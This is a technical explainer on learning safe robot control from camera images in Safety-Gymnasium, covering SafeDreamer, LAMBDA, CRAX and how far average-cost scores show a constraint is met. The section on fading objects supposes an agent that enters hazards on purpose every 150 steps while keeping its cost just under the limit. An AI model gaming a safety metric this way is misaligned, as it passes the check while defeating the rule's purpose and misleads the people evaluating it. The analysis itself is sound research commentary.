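| FadingEasy | Reach a series of goals | Entering any of 8 hazards | 10 hazards, which fade, and 10 vases that the robot must not hit |

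In Safety-Gymnasium, a step that breaks two rules probably receives a higher cost than a step that breaks one. Ji and colleagues criticise Safety Gym for recording every violation as a 1, regardless of how many obstacles the robot hit or how hard it hit them.

In Safety-Gymnasium's *BuildingPush*, the robot can touch the one oil drum at level 1 at no cost, but touching any of the four at level 2 incurs a cost. An agent can't tell from a drum's appearance which rule applies, so it has to learn this from the cost signal.

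In Safety-Gymnasium's *BuildingButton*, the target changes as soon as the robot touches the right machine, so the robot is then touching a wrong one. The task therefore suspends the cost of touching machines for the next 10 steps. The goal lidar reads zero during those steps, so even an agent with sensor readings has to wait to find out where to go.

Race episodes last at most 500 steps and end when the robot reaches the goal, whereas FormulaOne, FadingEasy, BuildingButton and BuildingPush run for 1,000 steps. Under the usual cost limit of 25, a robot can be unsafe on 5% of its steps in a 500-step Race episode, or more if it reaches the goal early, compared with 2.5% in a 1,000-step episode.

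At level 2 of Race, the robot starts almost 4 metres from where it starts at level 1. The reward still measures straight-line progress towards the goal, and Safety-Gymnasium's *Race* warns that an agent cannot work out the best route from reward alone. Presumably the track bends, so a robot that always heads straight for the goal would run into a wall. The same page mistakenly gives the loading instruction for the ordinary Goal task under level 1, so anyone who copies it gets a different task without an error message.

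In FormulaOne, the robot starts each episode at one of seven checkpoints, chosen at random, and its goal is the next checkpoint. At level 2, barriers are ten times as likely to appear near a checkpoint as elsewhere, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *FormulaOne*. The robot therefore starts among obstacles and has to get past more of them to reach its goal.

### Objects that fade

In FadingEasy, objects fade steadily until they are fully transparent after 150 steps. A robot that drives into an invisible hazard still incurs the usual cost. The Safety-Gymnasium page *FadingEasy* compares the task to delayed matching-to-sample, a memory test in which a subject sees a pattern, waits after it disappears, and then picks it out from several others. The page mentions FadingHard as the harder version but doesn't give its rules.

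Only the goal fades at levels 0 and 1. Each goal is fully visible when it first appears, either at the start of the episode or when the robot reaches the previous goal. A robot that reaches every goal within 150 steps never has to steer towards an invisible one, so a fast robot may need little memory at these levels.

At level 2 the hazards fade too, but the vases do not. The hazards vanish if the robot goes 150 steps without a violation, and they become visible again only when it incurs a cost. An agent with no violations would have to avoid ten invisible hazards for the last 850 steps of the episode.

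This rule lets an agent gain information by entering hazards. Suppose it clips the edge of a hazard every 150 steps, which makes all ten hazards visible again. It would do so six times in an episode, and even if each visit lasted four steps, the total cost would be 24, within the limit of 25. The benchmark would count this agent as safe, although it entered the hazards on purpose to avoid having to remember where they were.

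Fading probably makes no difference to an agent that uses sensor readings, because the lidar works from objects' positions. For such an agent, FadingEasy should be much the same as the ordinary Goal task, which has the same numbers of hazards and vases. If an agent that sees only camera images does well on Goal but badly on FadingEasy at the same level, the most likely reason is poor memory.

### What lidar reports and a camera misses

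Real lidar sends out laser beams and measures how far each one travels before it hits something. By default, Safety-Gymnasium uses a simplification called pseudo-lidar. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects*, pseudo-lidar goes through all the objects of one class, such as hazards, checks which are in range, and records each of those in the sensor that points towards it. Each class has its own ring of 16 sensors, each covering 22.5 degrees.

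For an object at distance D, the documentation gives the lidar reading as D divided by the maximum range, which is 3 metres in these tasks. This is probably a misprint for one minus that fraction, because as printed, an object touching the robot would give a reading of 0, the same as no object at all. The coloured markers that display the lidar on screen also get brighter as an object comes closer, which fits a reading that rises with proximity.

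A forward camera gives different information:

| | Default lidar | Forward camera |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | All round the robot | Ahead only |
| Range | 3 metres | As far as the view is clear |
| Objects behind other objects | Detected | Hidden |
| Type of object | Given by the ring that responds | Inferred from appearance |
| Distance | Given by the reading | Inferred, unless the image includes depth |

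A researcher can switch to "natural lidar", which measures distances along simulated beams and is closer to a real lidar. According to the documentation, this makes tasks significantly harder. Ji and colleagues note that Safety Gym's version could not detect low-lying objects.

In most of these tasks the robot starts facing a random direction, so objects can be outside the camera's narrow view from the first step. If the camera covers 90 degrees, any given object starts out of view in about three episodes in four. In BuildingPush, the box can also hide whatever the robot is pushing it towards.

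FormulaOne is probably an exception to the rule that images give the agent less to work with. Checkpoints are at least 9 metres apart, so at the start of an episode the goal is always beyond the lidar's range. The agent has no lidar for the walls, although touching them adds to the cost. If it relies on sensor readings, it has to learn where the walls are by hitting them, and it has no direct reading of its own position on the circuit. A camera can show the track ahead. Race has no wall lidar either, which may be why its developers stress visual information at level 2.

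### The formal problem

In a constrained Markov decision process, the policy π(a | s) receives the whole state s. When the agent has only a camera, the simulator still calculates the cost, C(s, a), from the true state, but the policy receives an image

o_t = f(s_t),

where f stands for rendering the scene from the camera's position. Many states can produce the same image. A policy without memory chooses its action from the current image alone, so it has the form π(a_t | o_t). A policy with memory can use everything the agent has seen and done so far:

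π(a_t | o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, …, o_t).

The constraint stays the same, and costs from objects the agent could not see still count towards it. This makes the task partially observable. The multi-agent velocity tasks can be partially observable too, but there the missing information is mostly about the joints teammates control.

An ideal memory would keep a probability for every state the simulator might be in. Call this probability p_t(s). After each action, the agent would first predict where the robot and the objects could have moved, and then discard every state that doesn't match the new image:

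p_{t+1}(s′) ∝ Σ_s P(s′ | s, a_t) · p_t(s) if f(s′) = o_{t+1}, and 0 otherwise.

Here P is the probability that action a_t leads from state s to state s′, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The agent could then estimate the immediate cost of any action as Σ_s p_t(s) · C(s, a). This calculation is impractical for real images because there are too many possible states, so a neural network has to learn a workable substitute.

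### A hazard behind the robot

Suppose the agent is playing BuildingButton at level 1 and another robot is coming straight towards it. The agent can reverse or turn aside. Turning is slower and leaves the two robots in contact for 4 steps. Reversing avoids contact, but if a risk area is just behind the agent's robot, the robot spends 10 steps inside it. Each step of contact or in the risk area adds 1 to the cost. The step counts and the cost per step are invented for this example.

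| What is behind the robot | Cost of reversing | Cost of turning aside |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0 | 4 |
| Risk area | 10 | 4 |

The camera shows the same image in both cases. The right response is to reverse if the floor behind is open and to turn aside if it is not. A policy without memory cannot do both, because it must reverse with the same probability, q, in each case. If the two cases are equally common, its average cost is

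½ · 4(1 − q) + ½ · [10q + 4(1 − q)] = 4 + q.

With only the current image, the agent does best by never reversing, for an average cost of 4. An agent with information about what is behind it would reverse in the first case and turn in the second, for an average of 2. More training or a larger network would not close this gap as long as the policy receives only the current image. With lidar, the agent could reach an average of 2 without memory, because one of the rear sensors would detect the risk area.

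Memory helps if the agent has already seen the risk area. For example, if it saw the area and drove around it a few seconds ago, it can infer that the area is now behind the robot. If the agent is unsure, it should reverse only when the probability of a risk area behind the robot is below 0.4, since the expected penalty for reversing is 10 times that probability and the penalty for turning is 4.

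Memory doesn't help with things the agent has never seen. At the start of an episode, the robot doesn't know what is behind it and can only check by turning around, which takes time it could have spent earning reward. To perform well, a camera-only agent may therefore have to learn to look around before it moves, which an agent with all-round lidar doesn't need to do.

### Learning from pixels

The agent has to learn to extract from images the information that sensor readings would have provided directly. In BuildingButton at level 1, the Point robot's readings consist of 76 numbers, 12 from its own sensors and 64 from four rings of lidar. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, and none of them directly gives a distance or a speed.

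The agent can judge distance in a single colour image from an object's apparent size or how low it appears in the picture. A depth image gives the distance directly, which should help the agent avoid machines, vases and walls. Depth images are much less useful for hazards in the ordinary navigation tasks, because these are flat patches with almost the same depth as the floor around them. The agent has to recognise them by colour.

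A single image doesn't show how fast the robot or an obstacle is moving, so a common remedy is to give the network the last few images together. This is enough to estimate speed, but not to remember a hazard that left the picture 100 steps ago. For that, the agent needs a network that carries information from step to step, such as a recurrent network, and it must learn what to keep.

The cost signal helps little with any of this. The distance reward indicates at nearly every step whether the agent is moving in a useful direction, while the cost is zero most of the time. In Ji and colleagues' results with sensor readings, even PPO, which ignores cost, was unsafe on only about 5% of steps in the Point robot's Goal task at level 1. An agent exactly at the cost limit has 500 unsafe steps in a batch of 20,000. If each visit to a hazard lasts 10 steps, those 500 steps come from only about 50 separate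 mistakes, and the agent has fewer to learn from as it gets safer.

When the robot incurs a cost, the current camera image often gives little information about the cause. Once the robot is inside a hazard, the hazard is partly or wholly underneath it and may be out of the camera's view. The image can then look just like one taken on open floor, even though the cost is 1 inside the hazard and 0 on open floor. A critic that receives only the current image can at best predict the average of the two costs. To learn what caused the cost, the agent has to connect it with earlier images in which the hazard was still ahead.

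An agent that learns to avoid hazards may only have learned to avoid a certain colour. Lesy, Troch and colleagues built a variant called Distracting Safety Gymnasium that can test for this by changing the colours of the goal, hazards and vases at every time step and replacing the background with photographs or video. The safety rules stay the same, so the agent has to learn to ignore these changes. When a hazard has no fixed colour and depth barely distinguishes it from the floor, its round outline is the most reliable cue left.

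## How well do agents trained on camera images avoid violations?

Ji and colleagues published no scores from images for any of their 54 tasks when they launched Safety-Gymnasium. The best evidence since then comes from SafeDreamer, an algorithm by some of the same researchers. Using only camera images, it reduced the cost from violations to almost zero on five navigation tasks and one level of FormulaOne. However, it had both front and rear cameras on the navigation tasks, and simpler algorithms in a related suite did much worse with images than with sensor readings.

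### LAMBDA and the older Safety Gym

Agents learned from images in Safety Gym before Safety-Gymnasium existed. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAMBDA, which learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. The agent practices mostly on these predictions, so it needs fewer steps in the simulator.

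At every step, the world model combines the latest image with a summary of the agent's past observations and actions. This produces an internal state, a list of numbers that the policy receives instead of the image. The internal state serves as the policy's memory, a learned substitute for the probabilities p_t(s) that an ideal memory would keep. Given an internal state and an action, the model can also predict the next internal state, the reward and the cost.

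A policy that practises inside a model can learn to exploit its mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a route through a hazard is free of cost, the policy will learn to take that route. LAMBDA therefore samples five plausible versions of the model, all consistent with the recorded experience, and uses the highest prediction of return and the highest prediction of cost. In symbols, with p standing for a version of the model, it looks for the policy that will

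maximise max_p J^R(π, p) subject to max_p J^C(π, p) ≤ b.

Suppose the five versions predict costs of 8, 12, 15, 18 and 30 for the same policy. The average, 16.6, is within a limit of 25, but LAMBDA uses the highest prediction, 30, and so makes the policy more careful. Optimism about return encourages the agent to try promising behaviour, and pessimism about cost keeps it away from places where the model may be wrong. As and colleagues found that replacing the highest predictions with averages made the policies less safe and lowered their returns.

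LAMBDA was tested on six Safety Gym tasks with a violation limit of 25 and five random seeds. Each observation was a single 64-by-64-pixel colour image from the robot's point of view. The agent trained for one million steps on PointGoal1, PointGoal2 and CarGoal1, and for two million on PointButton1, PointPush1 and DoggoGoal1. Each name combines the robot, task and level. A million steps with the Point robot would take about half an hour on a real robot, but the computation took about 18 hours.

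LAMBDA was the only algorithm that met the limit on all six tasks. The others were PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and CPO, which As and colleagues ran using Ray and colleagues' procedure, so those agents presumably had sensor readings such as lidar. If so, the agent with a camera was safer than the agents with lidar. With LAMBDA, the four-legged Doggo also learned to walk without readings of its joint angles.

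The safety constraint seems to have reduced LAMBDA's reward very little. Yarden As and colleagues also trained a version that ignored safety, and the safe version earned just as much reward on PointGoal1, CarGoal1 and PointButton1.

The exception was PointPush1, where LAMBDA never learned to push the box to its target and the other algorithms earned more reward. Yarden As and colleagues attribute the failure to partial observability, which is plausible because the box can hide the target from a camera but not from the default lidar.

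### How SafeDreamer chooses an action

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) extends DreamerV3, a general-purpose algorithm that learns a world model but does not account for cost. It adds a cost predictor to the world model, a critic that estimates long-term cost, and three ways of using them to act safely.

The world model trains on recorded sequences of 16 actions. It learns to reconstruct the camera image, the reward and the cost from its internal state, and to predict the next part of that state before the next image arrives. Reconstructing images gives the network something to learn from at every step, even when the cost is zero.

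The simplest of the three versions, online safety-reward planning (OSRP), works out each action by trial and error inside the model:

1. The world model updates its internal state with the latest image.
2. The planner draws 500 random plans, each a sequence of 15 actions, from a bell-shaped distribution.
3. For every plan, the model predicts the rewards and costs that would follow, and the reward critic estimates what would come after the last action.
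4. If enough plans have a predicted cost under the limit, the planner keeps the ones with the highest return among them. If too few do, it keeps the plans with the lowest cost.
5. The planner moves its distribution towards the plans it has kept and draws again, for six rounds in total.
6. The robot carries out only the first action of the final plan, and the process starts again.

Each action therefore rests on about 3,000 imagined sequences.

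The limit applies to a whole episode, but a plan covers only a small part of one. SafeDreamer scales the plan's cost up. If c_1, …, c_H are the predicted costs over a plan of H steps and L is the length of an episode, the estimate for the episode, leaving out discounting, is

(c_1 + … + c_H) · L / H.

With a plan length of H = 15 and an episode length of L = 1,000 simulator steps, one certain violation in the plan becomes an estimated 67 violations for the episode. Each action lasts four simulator steps, so if L counts actions instead, it is 250 and the estimate is 17. Both estimates exceed the cost limit, which Huang and colleagues set at 2 instead of the usual 25, so the planner rejects such a plan.

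The limit is above zero because the learned predictor gives a small positive cost even for a perfectly safe plan. With a limit of zero, the planner could reject every plan, and it would then only look for the lowest cost and ignore reward.

OSRP can miss a danger that lies more than 15 actions ahead. The second version, OSRP-Lag, adds a Lagrangian penalty. Once enough plans are under the limit, it ranks them by

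return − λ · long-term cost,

where the cost critic's estimate extends beyond the end of the plan. The weight λ depends on the costs of real episodes and follows the same kind of feedback controller as in CPPO-PID.

Planning before every action is slow, so the third version, BSRP-Lag, trains a policy in advance on imagined sequences of 15 steps, again with a Lagrangian penalty. The policy then chooses each action directly from the current internal state.

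### Results on five navigation tasks

Huang and colleagues trained SafeDreamer from images on PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointPush1, PointButton1 and CarGoal1. Each run lasted two million steps, and they repeated every experiment five times. They compared SafeDreamer with LAMBDA, unconstrained DreamerV3, and Safe SLAC, which learns a compact summary of the images and applies a Lagrangian penalty. Another baseline planned with the real simulator instead of a learned model.

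Final costs were close to zero on all five tasks. Averaged over the tasks, BSRP-Lag had a similar return to LAMBDA and 94.3% less cost. Huang and colleagues publish the results for each task only as graphs, so readers can't check these scores as precisely as the launch results.

SafeDreamer matched DreamerV3's return on PointGoal1 and PointPush1, which is more convincing than its near-zero cost, since a robot that stood still would also have a cost near zero. The SafeDreamer paper doesn't claim the same for the other three tasks, which suggests that avoiding violations reduced return there.

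No version was best on every task. On PointButton1, where obstacles move, OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag, perhaps because it could predict their movements before each action. On PointPush1, the best technique was to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the middle of the box. BSRP-Lag learned this, but both planning versions struggled to find it because a random plan of 15 actions rarely contains such a precise manoeuvre. On PointGoal2, OSRP-Lag was more cautious than OSRP.

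PointButton1 is particularly demanding. In Ji and colleagues' results with sensor readings, only one of the eight cost-aware algorithms met the cost limit of 25 on it, and its return was −0.12. The baseline that planned in the real simulator also failed to stay safe on this task, despite perfect predictions. Huang and colleagues explain that it planned only a few steps ahead and had no critic to estimate later costs. It also evaluated only 150 plans at a time, compared with SafeDreamer's 500.

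The stricter limit complicates the comparison with LAMBDA. Huang and colleagues gave LAMBDA and Safe SLAC the same limit of 2, although As and colleagues had tested LAMBDA with a limit of 25. Under the usual limit, a 94.3% reduction might not change which algorithm ranks higher. The lower limit probably also reduced SafeDreamer's return somewhat, since lowering the limit tended to reduce both cost and return when Huang and colleagues varied it on PointGoal1.

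### What a rear camera changes

SafeDreamer's agents had both a front and a rear camera view, while LAMBDA's agents in Safety Gym had only a forward view. Huang and colleagues say they rearranged the cameras to give planning algorithms more information, and they credit the arrangement to Ji and colleagues.

The rear view shows the agent an important part of what the front camera misses. If each camera covers 90 degrees, a randomly placed object starts out of sight in about half of episodes, compared with three quarters with the front camera alone. In the earlier example of a robot that must either reverse or turn aside, a rear camera would reduce the lowest average cost an agent without memory can achieve from 4 to 2.

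Even with the second, rear camera, the robot cannot see to its sides, and a box in front of it can still hide the target. The rear view alone therefore cannot explain SafeDreamer's success on PointPush1, unless the robot learned to push the box while driving backwards. Other possible explanations are the better world model, the new position of the front camera, and differences between the boxes in the two suites.

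Huang and colleagues ran all their image experiments with identical settings, so LAMBDA and Safe SLAC presumably had the rear view too, which would make the paper's comparison between algorithms fair in this respect. But the difference between SafeDreamer's scores and those in As and colleagues' paper can't be attributed entirely to the algorithm.

An easy way to measure the effect of the rear camera would be to train SafeDreamer on PointGoal1 with the front camera only, then with both, and change nothing else. Huang and colleagues varied many other parts of the system but did not report this test.

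### One score on FormulaOne

FormulaOne is the only task from the Safe Vision family that Huang and colleagues tested. They used level 1 and compared BSRP-Lag with DreamerV3:

| Algorithm | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 32.2 ± 1.22 | 56.36 ± 2.32 |
| SafeDreamer (BSRP-Lag) | 25.3 ± 0.51 | 0.43 ± 0.08 |

SafeDreamer kept 79% of DreamerV3's return and removed more than 99% of the cost. Its cost was close to zero after 1.5 million steps. The input was a single 64-by-64-pixel colour image, apparently from the robot's point of view. If there was no rear view, this is a purer test of learning from a camera than the five navigation tasks.

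The result shows that a camera is enough to avoid nearly all violations on this circuit, but SafeDreamer's return is not the best possible under the usual cost limit of 25. A robot that used DreamerV3's policy in a random 43% of episodes and SafeDreamer's in the rest would have an average cost of 24.5 and an average return of 28.3, which is 12% higher than SafeDreamer's. This robot would meet the limit, but it would be undesirable because it would drive recklessly in about two of every five episodes. The table contains no other cost-aware algorithm, so readers cannot tell from it whether the task is hard for LAMBDA or for a plain Lagrangian method.

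Avoiding violations reduced the return much less in another racing test, which Huang and colleagues ran outside Safety-Gymnasium. In Car-Racing, the agent sees the car from above and incurs a cost when a wheel skids. SafeDreamer had a return of 763 and a cost of 0.04, while DreamerV3 had a return of 775 and a cost of 580. The two tests differ in too many ways to attribute the smaller loss of return to the overhead view, but they show that the loss depends heavily on the task.

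### The same task from readings and from images

Huang and colleagues also trained SafeDreamer from sensor readings on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. It had higher returns and lower costs than the algorithms without a world model, which reduced cost but earned little reward. These runs might seem to show what an agent loses when it has only a camera, but the set-up changed along with the input:

| | Images | Sensor readings |
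|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | Front and rear camera views | A modified list of readings |
| Cost limit for SafeDreamer | 2 | 0 |
| How it predicts cost | With a learned cost predictor | By calculating it from predicted readings |

The last row matters most because an agent that predicts its future lidar readings can work out from them whether it will be inside a hazard, while an agent with a camera has to learn what a violation looks like from a few examples. If the two sets of runs had different costs, the cause could be the camera, the limit or the method of prediction.

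Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in another suite, *CRAX*, which rebuilds several of Safety-Gymnasium's navigation and speed-limit tasks to run entirely on a graphics processor and adds new ones. They trained PPO, PPO-Lag, P3O and FOCOPS on the same tasks with three kinds of input: sensor readings, images from a camera on the robot, and images from a camera watching the robot from outside. They used ten random seeds, a cost limit of 25 and 500 million steps per run. The images were again 64 by 64 pixels.

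On five of the eight tasks, no algorithm learned anything useful from images, not even PPO, which has no safety constraint. On the other three (Goal, Push and Circle, all with the Point robot at level 1), every algorithm got less reward using the robot's own camera than using sensor readings. With the camera, results also varied more between runs, and the cost limit was harder to meet.

The outside camera gave the worst results, although it can show what is behind the robot. Returns were lower still, costs were the hardest to control, and no algorithm learned to push the box. Hidden objects therefore cannot fully explain the poor scores from images. With an outside camera, the agent has to find its robot in a small picture and work out which way the robot is facing before it can relate a hazard to its next movement. A camera on the robot avoids this problem because an object on the left of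 the image is on the robot's left.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that learning to act safely from images is largely unsolved, while Huang and colleagues report almost no violations with 1/250 as many steps. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the conclusion of Tomilin and colleagues applies to algorithms that learn a policy directly from reward and cost. They tested no algorithms with a world model, which they name as a gap in their evaluation.

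A world model could help because its internal state provides memory and because it learns from the images themselves. In the CRAX experiments, the network that processed the images learned only from reward and cost.

Huang and colleagues' experiments support the second explanation. When they stopped training the world model to reconstruct images on PointGoal1, return rose more slowly and cost did not fall. On PointGoal2, a larger internal state reduced cost more. Giving unsafe steps more weight in the cost predictor's training also helped on both tasks, probably because such steps are rare in the data. All three results suggest that SafeDreamer is safe only to the extent that its internal state captures where the hazards are.

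The world model may not account for the whole gap, since the two papers use different simulators and cameras. Running SafeDreamer on the CRAX tasks would settle much of the question. Five of the eight tasks would be a hard test, because even an unconstrained agent failed to learn them from images.

### Tasks that would test memory

Huang and colleagues did not test the Building, Race or Fading tasks. LAMBDA's results come from the older Safety Gym, and CRAX has its own set of tasks. Other recent vision-based safety research has moved to different suites. *SafeDojo* (2026), for example, uses SafeLIBERO, a set of robot-arm tasks with obstacles, to train models that follow written instructions.

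The Fading tasks would be an especially informative test of SafeDreamer, because they require the agent to remember objects that have become invisible. Some evidence suggests that its world model can do this for a while. Given 25 images, it can predict the next 45 steps from the robot's actions alone, and in Huang and colleagues' examples it predicted where goals it had already seen would appear later.

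FadingEasy at level 2 can require a much longer memory, up to 850 steps. SafeDreamer's world model trains on sequences of 16 actions, or 64 simulator steps, so it gets little direct training in retaining information for longer. SafeDreamer could do well on PointGoal1 with two cameras and still drive into hazards in FadingEasy that it saw clearly at the start of the episode.

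## How far can these scores be trusted as evidence that a constraint is met?

A cost below 25 is fair evidence that a policy breaks its safety rule on fewer than 25 steps per episode on average, if conditions match those in training. It is weak evidence about any single episode, and it doesn't measure how much harm a violation would do or how many violations the agent committed during training.

### What an average can hide

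Suppose three agents each run ten test episodes under a cost limit of 25:

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent | Agent just over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each episode | 25 in all ten | 0 in nine, 250 in one | 26 in all ten |
| Average cost | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Episodes with a cost above 25 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Average over the worst tenth of episodes | 25 | 250 | 26 |

The steady agent and the erratic agent both pass the benchmark. The third agent fails, although its worst episode is far milder than the erratic agent's.

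An average does rule some things out. Cost is never negative, so Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability theory, applies. If C is the total cost of an episode and its true average is 25, then

P(C ≥ x) ≤ 25 / x.

A policy that meets the limit can therefore have a cost of 250 or more in at most one episode in ten, and can be unsafe for all 1,000 steps in at most one episode in forty. The inequality sets no bound on how often costs of 25 or less occur, so the policy may break the rule in every episode.

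Ray and colleagues list alternative constraints. A chance constraint might allow a cost above 25 in at most 5% of episodes. A constraint on the conditional value at risk limits the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst tenth. A per-state constraint limits the expected cost of the next action. The strictest rule allows no unsafe steps.

In this example, only the steady agent would pass either the chance constraint or a limit of 25 on the worst tenth of episodes. If the chance constraint counted only episodes with a cost above 100, the third agent would also pass, but the erratic one would still fail. All three would fail a rule that allowed no violations.

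The main argument for using the average is that an algorithm can estimate it from little data. A batch of 20,000 steps contains 20 full episodes, so an estimate for the worst tenth would use only two of them.

### What the logs could support

The simulator returns a cost at every step, so anyone who saves the test episodes can calculate every row of the table above. The published results contain only averages, and readers cannot calculate the other rows from these unless the average is exactly zero, which means that no test episode contained a violation.

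SafePO also logs the variance of the cost during training, according to Ji and colleagues. If this is the variance between episodes, it would put a tighter bound on the share of high-cost episodes than the average alone. For example, a policy with an average cost of 10 could have a cost of 50 or more in up to 20% of episodes. If the standard deviation of the cost is also 10, that could happen in at most about 6% of episodes, by a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality.

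Even a thousand safe episodes cannot prove that a policy will never break a rule, because it might still do so in situations that did not come up. A proof requires a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides such models for three simple systems: a pole balanced on a cart, a drone that moves only up and down, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Algorithms can use the equations of motion directly, and each constraint is an inequality that must hold at every step.

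### Ten test episodes, three training runs

Ten episodes are too few to measure a rare but serious failure. If the erratic agent has a 10% chance of a bad episode each time, it has a 35% chance of no bad episodes in ten, which gives an average cost of 0 and makes the policy look perfect. It has a 39% chance of exactly one, for an average of 25, which looks borderline, and a 26% chance of two or more, for an average of at least 50, which looks clearly unsafe.

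With only ten episodes, even a result with no violations is weak evidence that a constraint is met. The true share of episodes with a violation could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that this share is below 1% takes about 300 episodes without a violation.

The number of training runs also matters. An average over several random seeds combines different policies. If two policies have a cost of 0 and a third has a cost of 75, the average meets a limit of 25, but a robot running the third policy would have three times the permitted cost. Ray and colleagues used three seeds, and the curves on FSRL's *Benchmarks*, a results page for another library, are also averages over three. In a comparison of software libraries, Ji and colleagues report results based on ten evaluations "using over 3 seeds", which could mean exactly three or more than three.

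Limited compute is a good reason to use few seeds but a poor one to use few test episodes. Each seed requires a new training run, so testing nine algorithms on 46 single-agent tasks requires 1,242 runs with three seeds and 4,140 with ten. Running test episodes takes much less compute, since 300 episodes take 300,000 steps, or 3% of the ten million steps for which Ray and colleagues trained their Point and Car robots.

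Differences between implementations can also decide whether an algorithm passes. Ji and colleagues compared their versions of PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag with OpenAI's older code on four navigation tasks. In four of the eight comparisons, their version exceeded the limit and OpenAI's did not:

| Task at level 1 | Algorithm | Normalised cost in SafePO | Normalised cost in OpenAI's code |
|---|---|---|---|
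| Goal, Point robot | PPO-Lag | 1.50 | 0.77 |
| Button, Point robot | PPO-Lag | 1.32 | 0.96 |
| Button, Point robot | TRPO-Lag | 1.29 | 0.92 |
| Button, Car robot | TRPO-Lag | 1.08 | 0.78 |

The ranking on the Point robot's Goal task differs between OpenAI's code and SafePO. With OpenAI's code, PPO-Lag is just ahead of TRPO-Lag, with normalised returns of 0.66 and 0.65. In SafePO, PPO-Lag fails and TRPO-Lag passes.

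Rankings had changed once before. Ray and colleagues found that Lagrangian methods kept to the limit more reliably than CPO. This contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, and they inferred that their tasks were harder than the ones its developers had used to test it.

The best argument for these small tests is that others can repeat and extend them. SafePO saves trained policies, so a researcher can run one for another 300 episodes without retraining it. OmniSafe publishes its settings, scripts, raw data and training logs for the same tasks.

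### Violations during training

A final score doesn't measure safety during training. The cost rate, which Ray and colleagues recommended, does, because it is the average cost per step over all of training. With episodes of 1,000 steps, an average training episode meets the limit of 25 if the cost rate is 0.025 or less. Even at a rate of 0.025, a robot that trains for ten million steps takes 250,000 unsafe steps.

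Ray and colleagues averaged their results over 18 tasks. PPO-Lag's excess cost at the end of training was 2.6% of PPO's, but its cost rate was 24.5% of PPO's, partly because the cost rate also includes violations that the limit permits. For CPO, the figures were 59.3% and 64.6%.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate has weaknesses. A run that swings between very safe and very unsafe policies can have the same rate as a steady run, and a long run can have a low rate despite a dangerous start. They still prefer it to measures that count only the cost above the limit, because equal total costs usually mean equal risk.

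Whether training violations matter depends on where the robot learns. If all training happens in simulation, only the finished policy can hurt anyone, so a final score is the right measure. Ray and colleagues expected learning in the real world to become more common, because interactions between people and AI systems are hard to simulate. They also point out that an algorithm without a world model or a store of past experience has to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

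Ji and colleagues report what proportion of training each algorithm spent in categories from "Strongly Unsafe" to "Strongly Safe". These proportions pool 46 single-agent tasks, so they don't show how many violations an agent committed before it learned any particular task.

### Counting violations without weighing them

Ji and colleagues object that Safety Gym's 0-or-1 costs leave out information an algorithm could learn from. If the cost of hitting a vase depended on how fast the vase then moved, the algorithm could distinguish a light touch from a hard blow. Their criticism concerns Safety Gym's default setting. The software, by Ray and colleagues, also returns a separate cost for each type of hazard, and users can choose to add these up.

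Safety-Gymnasium's speed limits have the weakness that Ji and colleagues criticise. Each step over the limit adds the same cost, however large the excess. An Ant that runs 1% over the limit for 30 steps has a cost of 30 and fails, while one that runs at twice the limit for 20 steps has a cost of 20 and passes, even though doubling a body's speed quadruples its kinetic energy and could make a collision far more damaging.

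A count is easier to interpret, however, because a cost of 25 means 25 unsafe steps. With graded costs, someone has to decide how many light touches are as bad as one hard blow. This is much like choosing a fixed penalty for collisions, which constraints were supposed to make unnecessary. An example in *Cost Function*, from the documentation for another library, MASA-Safe-RL, adds 10 to the cost for a collision. Under a limit of 25, that choice of 10 would allow two collisions but not three.

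A benchmark could avoid part of this problem by publishing the severity of the worst violation, such as the highest speed in any test episode, alongside the count. If the count remained the official constraint, old and new scores would still be comparable.

### Limits that do not correspond to a harm

The speed limits are based on PPO's top speed, not on the speed at which an Ant would injure someone or a Hopper would damage its leg. When the developers revised the tasks, Hopper's limit doubled, although nothing suggests that fast hopping had become less dangerous. Staying below such a limit shows that an algorithm can keep within an assigned limit, but not that the resulting speed is safe.

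The cost limit of 25 is also a convention, and Ray and colleagues left the choice of limit to the system's designer. On a real robot, the acceptable number would depend on the type of violation, since one collision with a person might be more harmful than 25 brief overspeeds.

Setting limits relative to PPO is useful for comparing algorithms. It guarantees that safety and reward conflict, because an agent that ignores the limit will exceed it. A limit based on physical damage might be so high that even PPO would stay below it, and the task would then not test an algorithm's ability to meet a constraint. The rule also works for all six bodies without anyone having to decide what speed is dangerous for each one.

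### Which agent caused the violation?

Averaging costs over a team can hide which robot incurred them, and even separate costs for each robot do not show whether one robot pushed another into a hazard.

Researchers could use a simulator to help identify the cause of a violation. They would replay the moment before it, making one agent's action gentler and keeping the other's the same, and check whether the violation still happens. If an Ant exceeds its speed limit only when both agents push, this test would show that either agent could have prevented the violation.

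The test can also wrongly find neither agent responsible. If the Ant is moving so fast that it will exceed the limit unless both agents ease off, changing either action alone makes no difference. A fair test would therefore have to change the agents' actions together as well as separately.

When the agents control a single body, such as the Ant, the team's score is often enough, because a bystander cares only about how fast the Ant is moving. Knowing which agent is responsible matters more when the agents are separate robots, because an engineer who has to repair one of them needs to know which policy to change.

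### What other benchmarks test

In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) criticise Safety-Gymnasium for its limited support for modern algorithms and for offering few robots, constraints and goals in its locomotion tasks. Their benchmark extends Safety Gym with robots such as arms and a drone, and has 72 predefined tests. They build every algorithm on TRPO and use the same network size throughout, so differences in score are more likely to come from how each algorithm handles safety. They also set the target cost to zero and report the cost rate.

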